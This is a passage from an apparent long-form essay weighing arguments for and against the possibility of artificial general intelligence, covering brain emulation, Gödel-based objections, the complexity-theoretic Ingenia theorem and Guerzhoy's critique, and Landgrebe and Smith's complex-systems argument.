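4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. "Defeaters" are things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

In this argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts follow laws. Penrose and some others deny that a computer could ever reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer program. If the brain relies on a physical process that no program can reproduce, engineers might build a device that uses the same process. This is a good reply, but it leaves open whether today's kinds of computers would be enough.

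The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers thinks it would have one, but he sets the question aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. This is reasonable if AGI means the ability to do certain tasks, since a simulated calculator gives real answers even though a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

Other critics told Chalmers that intelligence depends on having a body and a culture. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that engineers could put the emulation in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings too. This would take more resources but would not otherwise change the argument.

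The claim that we will have the capacity is the most doubtful. Chalmers expects that by the end of this century researchers will be able to simulate individual brain cells, their connections and how those connections change. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third century for the body and environment. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

### How far brain emulation has come

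Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation more strictly than Chalmers does. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

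To build an emulation, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of how its neurons behave in a living animal. Progress on the two has been uneven:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All | About half |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly unchecked | About 1 million |
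| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain, mostly unchecked | A tiny local sample |

The fly count comes from a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, published in September 2026. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map is the largest whole-brain connectome so far and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing part of the work.

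The company Eon Systems demonstrated a model fly in March 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and it makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. Each artificial neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires if the total gets high enough. The model has no rules for changing its connections, so it can't form memories. That is a serious gap if the aim is general intelligence, since almost all definitions of AGI include some kind of learning.

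After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He could find source code for some of the demonstrations, and most of those didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the one playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it was overtrained on a single track. It also made little use of its visual input.

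The roundworm is perhaps the best reason for caution about brain emulation. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and models now reproduce some of its behaviour. But when Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of various animals on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all ten. A wiring diagram doesn't specify how strongly each connection acts or how chemical signals alter the whole circuit. Researchers still don't know how to work out either from structure alone, or which biological details an emulation can leave out.

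*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation. Computing power is a smaller problem, since researchers have already run simulations close to the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons.

Collecting the data is expensive but getting much cheaper. Reconstructing the first roundworm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. At $1, the projected cost for around 2030, it would cost $86 billion. A mouse connectome is more realistic but still expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for the images, plus $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better AI has since reduced the need for checking.

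Scientists disagree about how soon any of this will lead to a human emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes it as a matter of when rather than if, and suggests a few decades. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether the plan is useful or feasible. A model trained to match recordings might also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

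None of this work has found a physical barrier, but it hasn't yet shown that emulation will work for any animal. Chalmers's estimate of "within centuries" seems easier to defend than "within decades".

### Argument 4: evolution produced intelligence

Chalmers's other argument doesn't require anyone to copy a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
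2. If evolution did that, we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works by variation and selection, without foresight. People can set goals, keep records and discard bad designs before building them, so they should be able to reach general intelligence much faster. They would also only need to find some process that leads to a similar result, not repeat the whole history of life.

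One objection to the evolutionary argument is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Whether intelligent life appears on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion, everyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where it appeared. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in response to Chalmers, although they noted that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence against the objection. Chalmers concluded that emulation should be the main argument and evolution a secondary one.

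The objection matters for Chalmers's prediction but not for whether AGI is possible in principle. If intelligence needed a one-in-a-trillion accident, a blind search for it might take far too long, but intelligence would still be possible. Without the words "before long", the evolutionary argument adds little to the fact that brains exist.

### What neural networks can represent

People sometimes argue that AGI is possible without appealing to biology. If intelligent behaviour is a function, meaning a rule that gives an output for every input, then a large enough neural network could represent it. The universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989, seem to support this. They cover continuous functions, whose output doesn't jump suddenly, on a bounded range of inputs. For any such function and any margin of error, some network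 with a single layer of hidden units matches the function to within that margin across that range.

The rough reason is that a hidden unit can act like a switch that turns on when the input passes a certain value. If one unit switches on at 0.30 and another cancels it at 0.31, they make a narrow bar, which the network can set to any height. A row of these bars can follow a curve. For y = x² between 0 and 1, about 100 bars keep the error to around 0.01.

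This doesn't show that the network would be a practical size. With 100 inputs and only ten divisions along each, the same method would need 10^100 bars. Much smaller networks work for many functions, but the theorems don't guarantee one.

The theorems also do not show that training would find the right network. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorems establish only that suitable settings exist. For example, some network can represent the function that decodes messages from a strong cipher with a fixed secret key, but if ordinary training could find that network from examples, the cipher would be useless. Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function on a bounded range of inputs in the first place.

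Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials, which are sums of powers of x, can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Nobody takes this as evidence that polynomials will become intelligent. The theorems about neural networks do rebut the claim that these networks can't represent the relevant functions, but the success of today's networks is much better evidence about what training can achieve.

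### Deutsch and Goertzel on what is missing

Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible. His 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in a shortened version, bases this view on the universality of computation. He also argues there that the field is taking the wrong approach and had made no progress in six decades.

Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. On this view, nobody simply extracts a theory from data, so a machine that turns experience and rewards into behaviour is the wrong kind of machine for AGI. Deutsch therefore considers AGI a problem for philosophy, and thinks programmers can't solve it until they understand what creativity is.

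Deutsch does think the answer may be fairly simple. He argues that people have this ability and apes don't, so the information needed for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". But those differences only work in combination with everything the two species share, and even a short answer can be very hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess.

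Goertzel replied the same year in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet*. He agreed that AGI is possible but not that a missing philosophical idea was holding it up. He argued instead that computers were too weak, AGI research had very little money, and it was hard to make many different components work together. The brain also seems to combine many specialised parts, but evolution adapted them closely to one another, and engineers have to do that themselves.

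Events since 2012 seem to support Goertzel on computing power and money, since both have grown enormously and AI systems have become much more capable. His point about components has held up less well, because much of the progress came from training one broad kind of network on more data. The claim of "no progress whatever" is also hard to defend, because some systems can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things and seeing what happens, which looks at least a little like guessing and criticising.

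In a later talk, summarised in Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch still said that AGI is inevitable but that progress in AI is not progress towards it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his view that nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, because human thinking is mainly about choosing what to pursue. This may be right about people, but it makes his claim difficult to check. If a machine kept producing good new explanations, the way it was trained would be an odd reason to deny that it could create them.

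### What the case leaves open

No known law of logic or physics forbids AGI. This argument is strongest for the claim that some artificial physical system could be an AGI. It is a little weaker for the claim that a computer program could be one, because that claim depends on the conjecture that computers can simulate whatever matters in a brain. The argument gives no particular support to the idea that foundation models will lead to AGI.

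How much AGI would cost, when it might be built and what method would work are all open questions. With fusion power, physicists had a working example in the Sun, and in the 1930s they worked out how it gets its energy from fusion. Decades of expensive research have still not produced a commercial fusion power station, and the designs engineers are pursuing look nothing like the Sun.

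## Do Gödel's theorem or complexity theory rule AGI out?

There are two mathematical arguments against the case for AGI. Some people use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Others use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to argue that nobody could train a human-like AI with realistic resources.

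### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to check. Peano arithmetic, a standard system for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

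Gödel assigned numbers to statements and proofs, which turns facts about proofs into facts about arithmetic. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F had a proof of G, then G would be false, and its negation would also be provable in F, because checking a proof is a calculation that can be carried out in F. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

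Mathematicians can rewrite G as the claim that some enormous equation has no whole-number solutions. Adding G to F as an axiom only produces a larger system that has its own unprovable statement. Gödel also showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Lucas's and Penrose's arguments

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that minds are therefore not machines. Suppose a mathematician called Ruth wonders whether her own mind is one:

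1. If Ruth's mind is a machine, some formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that Ruth could establish.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove its Gödel statement, G.
4. Ruth can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. So Ruth can establish something that F can't prove, and her mind is not that machine.

F could be any formal system, so Lucas concluded that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. Adding G to the machine's axioms wouldn't help, because Ruth could then find the improved machine's Gödel statement.

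Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find mathematical truth (quoted in *Paradigms for computation*). A procedure is sound if everything it proves is true. He says "knowably" because mathematicians might follow a sound procedure that they cannot recognise as sound. Penrose thinks this is unlikely, and suggests that the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that thinking could still be a kind of computation on Penrose's view, though not one that a Turing machine could carry out.

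The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

### Where these arguments fail

Turing answered a similar argument in a 1947 talk, before Lucas made his: "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but a computer can still guess that G is true and print it. People also guess, sometimes wrongly. If Ruth makes mistakes, the system that matches everything she would assert may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

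Lucas argued that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, while an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a program can also make mistakes and correct them.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a different objection in 1960. Ruth can use Gödel's reasoning to show only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, Ruth has to know that F is consistent. She has good reasons to believe this about Peano arithmetic, but F is supposed to describe all of her own mathematical reasoning, and might be far too complicated for her to check. Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they led to a contradiction.

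So the argument fails at the premise that Ruth can see that G is true. She can do this for many systems, but the argument works only if she can do it for the system that matches her own mind. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. He was inclined to think that the mind does surpass machines, but he didn't think his theorem proved it.

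*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which tries to avoid Putnam's objection by having Ruth rely on confidence in her own reasoning:

1. Suppose Ruth knows that F captures all her mathematical reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F plus the statement "F captures Ruth's reasoning". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so Ruth knows that F′ is sound.
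4. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true, although F′ can't prove it.
5. But F′ should now cover everything Ruth can work out. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning.

Chalmers took this version seriously in a 1995 review, but argued that the contradiction comes from assuming that Ruth knows her own reasoning is sound, whether or not she is a machine. Roughly, let S be the statement "Ruth will never establish S". If she established S, it would be false. She is certain that she never establishes anything false, so she concludes that she will never establish S. But that conclusion is S itself, so she has established it.

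Any reasoner who can think about their own reasoning and is certain that it is sound would have this problem, whether they are a computer or an immaterial soul. So Ruth should give up that certainty, and once she does, the argument gives her no reason to think she isn't a machine.

Even without these flaws, the arguments would concern an idealised mathematician who never makes mistakes, while most definitions of AGI require a machine to match real people. *Paradigms for computation* describes how people concluded from Gödel's theorem that computers would never be able to do certain things. Creative mathematics was an obvious candidate, but that prediction now looks wrong. By June 2026, AI systems had contributed to enough new proofs for Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) to raise the question of whether one might soon settle P versus NP, the most famous problem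 in theoretical computer science.

Gödel's theorem does limit AI in other ways. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that no agent whose reasoning is computable can work out, for every environment, how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such limits and concludes that those from logic rule out complete guarantees of security. But it assumes that intelligent behaviour is computable. These results limit what anyone could guarantee about an AGI, and similar limits apply to people if human reasoning is computable.

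### What "intractable" means

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. Suppose n is 100 and a computer does a billion steps a second. A method that needs n³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years.

P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would lead to fast methods for every problem in NP. Sudoku is NP-hard if the grids can be any size. NP-hard problems are intractable if some problems in NP are not in P. Guerzhoy describes this assumption, written P ≠ NP, as widely believed but unproven.

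### The Ingenia theorem

The best-known attempt to use these ideas against AGI is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation and that a human-like machine is possible in principle, though they find this kind of possibility uninteresting and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread." They claim that making such a machine by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time or data. So even if they are right, neither logic nor physics rules out AGI.

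They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has much better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many examples as she has time for of how people behave in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is called AI-by-Learning. She has a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a limit K on the size of her program. With a non-negligible probability, she must find a program A, no larger than K, such that:

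Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B would be acceptable. The size of the situations is n, and ε(n) is a margin that can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

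This is a very low standard. If 4 of 16 possible behaviours are acceptable, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program would only have to succeed 25.01% of the time.

To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a supply of examples, each with a string of n binary digits and a one-digit answer. They also give you a size limit k and promise that one of these is true:

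- some efficient program of size at most k always gives the right answer
- no program of size at most k does noticeably better than a coin toss

You have to specify which case you mean, and the cases can be hard to tell apart. If a strong cipher generates the answers, a short program containing the key is always right, but the answers look random to anyone without the key.

The proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable relies on Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, who settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

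1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, and give its examples to this method as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
3. Run the method several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably have found one that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, it can't have found one.
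5. So the test reveals which case is true, and Perfect-vs-Chance has a fast solution after all.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning. This is the Ingenia theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that engineers produce in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems decoys, which seem human only until someone tests them properly. They also argue that building human abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could make all the parts and combine them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

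### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D for two different things. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but when the proof gives Dr. Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, D can be any distribution that a reasonably fast program can sample from. The proof doesn't rule out a method that works well on human behaviour but fails completely on these other examples.

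The proof does show that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind. That is much less surprising, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but can't practically be learned from examples.

Guerzhoy supports his objection by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels that go with ImageNet photographs", every step still works, so learning to classify these photographs would also have to be intractable. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

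A defender of the theorem could answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while intractability concerns how difficulty increases as problems grow. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. A program can easily learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, however large the image is, yet the proof would imply that this task is intractable too.

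This objection seems decisive to me. The proof doesn't use any facts about people, so it can't show that people are especially hard to imitate.

### The worst case and the actual case

An NP-hardness result is usually about the worst case. It shows that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method works on every case of a problem, but any particular case may be easy. Guerzhoy compares this with SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions.

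Suppose you are planning a dinner, and your conditions include "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob and Cat can't both come". When each condition involves only two guests, one choice often forces the next. If Ann stays away, Bob has to come, so Cat can't. A computer can follow these chains to quickly find a guest list that works or show that there isn't one. If conditions can involve three guests, such as "Ann, Bob or Cat must come", the problem is NP-hard. That doesn't show that your own dinner is impossible to plan, since all your conditions might involve only two guests.

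Human behaviour is likewise one case. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates it, so a "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would succeed at once. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, so the claim that no fast method *can* exist must be about a large family of distributions. The theorem leaves open how hard it would be to find a good method for the one distribution we care about.

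Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing AI systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe, because writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word of a document far better than a random choice from the dictionary would. They might do worse in more complicated situations, but the theorem doesn't specify how complicated a situation has to be before learning fails.

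*Computational Complexity* describes AI and other advances in computing as already delivering "most of the good implications of P=NP". This is possible even if P ≠ NP, because the problems people want to solve are often much easier than the worst cases. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. That is too strong, because online banking depends on ciphers that are hard to break in practice. Worst-case hardness isn't enough for these ciphers, which must be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key.

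### How the original authors have answered

In one defence that Guerzhoy reports, van Rooij and colleagues stress that the distribution D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate samples from it. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, because a fast program can generate endless strings of nonsense that no person would ever produce.

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* without discussing Guerzhoy's objection. They wrote that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They accepted that AI systems may imitate people on narrow, well-defined tasks. However, the proof doesn't distinguish between narrow and general tasks, so this concession doesn't explain the success with ImageNet. In the problems the proof relies on, the only possible "behaviours"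 are 0 and 1.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn. It might be intractable for some reason nobody has found yet. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and this part of their criticism of the AI industry doesn't depend on their theorem.

### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would need a precise mathematical account of human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves. The proof would have to show that learning is intractable despite this structure. Psychology is nowhere near providing such an account, and Guerzhoy (2026) gives this as a common reason why arguments against language models can't yet become proofs.

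Someone might try to avoid this by proving that a small part of human behaviour is hard to learn, but that part would also have to matter for general intelligence. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no model can learn to predict the result without the key. Other people can't predict it either, so an AGI wouldn't have to. Fortnow (2026) argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that learning systems handle complexity with the help of probability. A model that can't break a cipher can treat the encrypted text as random, which is good enough for most purposes. If the training data includes the person's working, or the code for the cipher, the model might also learn to encrypt messages itself.

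It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no bias helps on every possible problem, but a suitable one can help enormously on a particular kind. The network that learned ImageNet had such a bias because it was convolutional. In an ordinary network, a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 connections to adjust. A convolutional network instead applies small detectors, perhaps 3 pixels by 3, across the whole image. Each detector has only nine connections to adjust, and once it has learned to recognise an edge in one corner, it can recognise edges everywhere. This works because objects in photographs look much the same wherever they appear.

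Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find a bias good enough for AGI. But a proof that AGI is impossible would have to show that no such bias exists, or that nobody could find one with realistic resources.

Guerzhoy argues that if producing human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or our evolution was an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such an accident. A simpler explanation is that producing human-level language is tractable, even though some other learning problems aren't.

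Children are an even more direct problem for this kind of proof, because they learn to behave like other people within about twenty years, from messy and incomplete examples, using a brain that runs on roughly 20 watts. They must start with very good biases, which evolution took a long time to produce. A valid proof would have to identify something about those biases that engineers could never discover or copy.

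## Does the nature of living minds rule AGI out?

Some philosophers and biologists think children succeed at learning because they have living brains in living bodies. They argue that human intelligence depends on something no computer program can have, such as a kind of complexity that mathematics can't capture, skill that people can't put into rules, or goals that come from being alive.

### Complex systems

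The boldest of these arguments comes from Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) distinguishes logic systems from complex systems. People can predict a logic system, such as a clock or a computer, almost exactly from equations and rules. They can't do this for a complex system, such as the weather or a living brain. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, takes seven features of complex systems from the book:

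- their parts, and even the kinds of parts they have, change over time
- different kinds of parts interact in different ways
- several physical forces act on them at once
- energy from outside stops them from settling down
- their boundaries and possible states shift with their surroundings
- small differences at the start can grow into large ones later
- they are non-ergodic

A computer can only run a model that somebody has built or that training has produced. Landgrebe and Smith argue that neither method will ever give an adequate model of a system with these features. If intelligence comes from such a system, no computer will have it.

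### One history and the average history

In their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on the last feature. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history matches the average over all the histories it could have had. Rolling a die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll it once will both average about 3.5.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. Each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

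If you start with £100, after two rounds you have £225, £90, £90 or £36, each equally likely. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for nearly all of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a set of examples. In the usual theory, the model will then also make few errors on new examples, provided they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no earlier data covered.

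The argument conflates non-ergodicity with unpredictability, but a non-ergodic process can be very easy to predict. Suppose a bag contains a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. You draw one and keep tossing it. The average over both possible histories is half heads, but yours will be all heads or all tails, so the process is non-ergodic. After one toss, you can predict all the others. The gamble is also easy to model, although Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not like it.

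Their case therefore depends on the claim that the future keeps differing from the past in ways no model can handle. Such a shift removes the theoretical guarantee, but a model may still work without it. People have no guarantee either when they move to a new country or start an unfamiliar job. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. This describes the ability reasonably well but doesn't explain why a machine couldn't have it.

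### Their answer to the simulation argument

In reply to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and could not predict an open environment.

This is true, but people can't predict an open environment either. If engineers connected an exact simulation of a nurse's brain to a suitable body, it would deal with a ward full of patients about as well as the nurse does. That would be enough for AGI on most definitions.

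Landgrebe and Smith also say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once someone knows its equations and starting state. So although they call AGI mathematically impossible, their argument describes an obstacle to finding the right program. It doesn't show that no such program exists, so it leaves AGI possible in principle.

### Rapaport's reply

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who taught at the same university as Smith, goes through the book's argument premise by premise. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

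1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
2. To do this, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "nobody can" in the third step. It might mean that no known mathematics is sufficient, or that no mathematics ever could be. The conclusion that AGI is impossible needs the second meaning, but he finds evidence only for the first. Landgrebe and Smith give Turing's result about programs that never stop as an example of what they mean by impossibility. Turing's proof derives a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith don't derive one from the assumption that someone will model a brain.

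They do argue that the necessary mathematics is extremely unlikely to be developed. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says this would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about calculus.

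He also rejects the first two steps, because an AGI may not need a very accurate model of anything. By the book's standard, self-driving cars would have to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are nowhere near that reliable, so it makes more sense to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Rapaport adds that any useful model leaves things out. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know the temperature and pressure of the gas, and a description of every atom would only get in the way.

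Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument never required perfection, because nobody knows how to model a complex system at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with their 2026 paper, where they describe language models as partial models of a complex system and accept that these models get syntax mostly right. Once partial models exist, people have to test how much they can do.

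### Does an ability require a model of the organ that has it?

Machines can often do what living things do without copying how they do it. Pocket calculators do arithmetic without a model of the brain, and Deep Blue played chess without one. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." But these are all single abilities, and one could reasonably suspect that general intelligence is more closely tied to the brain.

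Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, gives a better reason to doubt this. He grants that some complex systems are impossible to model adequately, and that brains may be among them. If so, nobody could build a program that makes every choice a particular person would make. But a model can simulate a realistic hurricane without predicting which houses a real one will hit, and a program could likewise have human-level intelligence without matching any actual person's every choice.

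Simon compares this with the drum machines of the 1980s. They couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people made music with them. A critic who denied that it was music would have had to show that the missing timing was essential. Landgrebe and Smith likewise need to show that whatever a program fails to reproduce about the brain is essential to intelligence.

They think the missing part is the ability to cope with a world full of complex systems. Simon replies that people don't cope with them especially well either. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People mostly get by with rules of thumb, many of which a computer can follow.

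Simon argues that nobody has identified an intellectual ability that people have and computation couldn't provide. He doesn't claim to have shown that computation is enough for intelligence, so some biological detail could still matter in a way nobody has noticed.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s and set out his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He rejected the idea that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. Most cyclists steer slightly towards the side they are falling to, but they couldn't tell you this and didn't learn to ride by being told. Dreyfus thought that much of human intelligence is like this. A good chess player often just sees a strong move, and a good host notices that a guest wants to leave. In Simon's summary, Dreyfus concluded that computers may know *that* something is so, but will never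 know *how* to do things.

Dreyfus also asked how a machine could tell which facts matter. If you carry a cup of tea into the next room, the tea moves with the cup and the colour of the walls stays the same. A program with a million facts would need rules for which ones to check, and further rules for when those rules apply. People rarely have this problem, and Dreyfus thought this was because they have bodies and needs, so some things in a situation already stand out as important.

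This was a strong argument against the AI of the time, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. It is much weaker against machine learning. A network can learn to recognise faces without anyone writing down rules for it, and the trained network contains nothing that looks like such rules. Some bodily skills can be learned this way too. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, are critics of AGI, but they accept that a four-legged robot controlled by a neural network can learn a fast, steady gait from the forces on its legs. This seems to be what Dreyfus meant by know-how.

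Dreyfus recognised in later work that neural networks avoid some of his objections. He still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had human-like bodies and needs. He may be right about some abilities, such as judging how much something will hurt. But engineers can build bodies and give a machine something like needs, so even if he is right, that would be a reason to design AGI differently rather than proof that it is impossible.

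### New uses for things

Roli and colleagues, who work in computer science and biology, think the real barrier is that organisms keep finding new opportunities in their surroundings. Psychologists call these affordances. A step offers you the chance to climb, and a locked door stops you from going in. The argument is roughly as follows:

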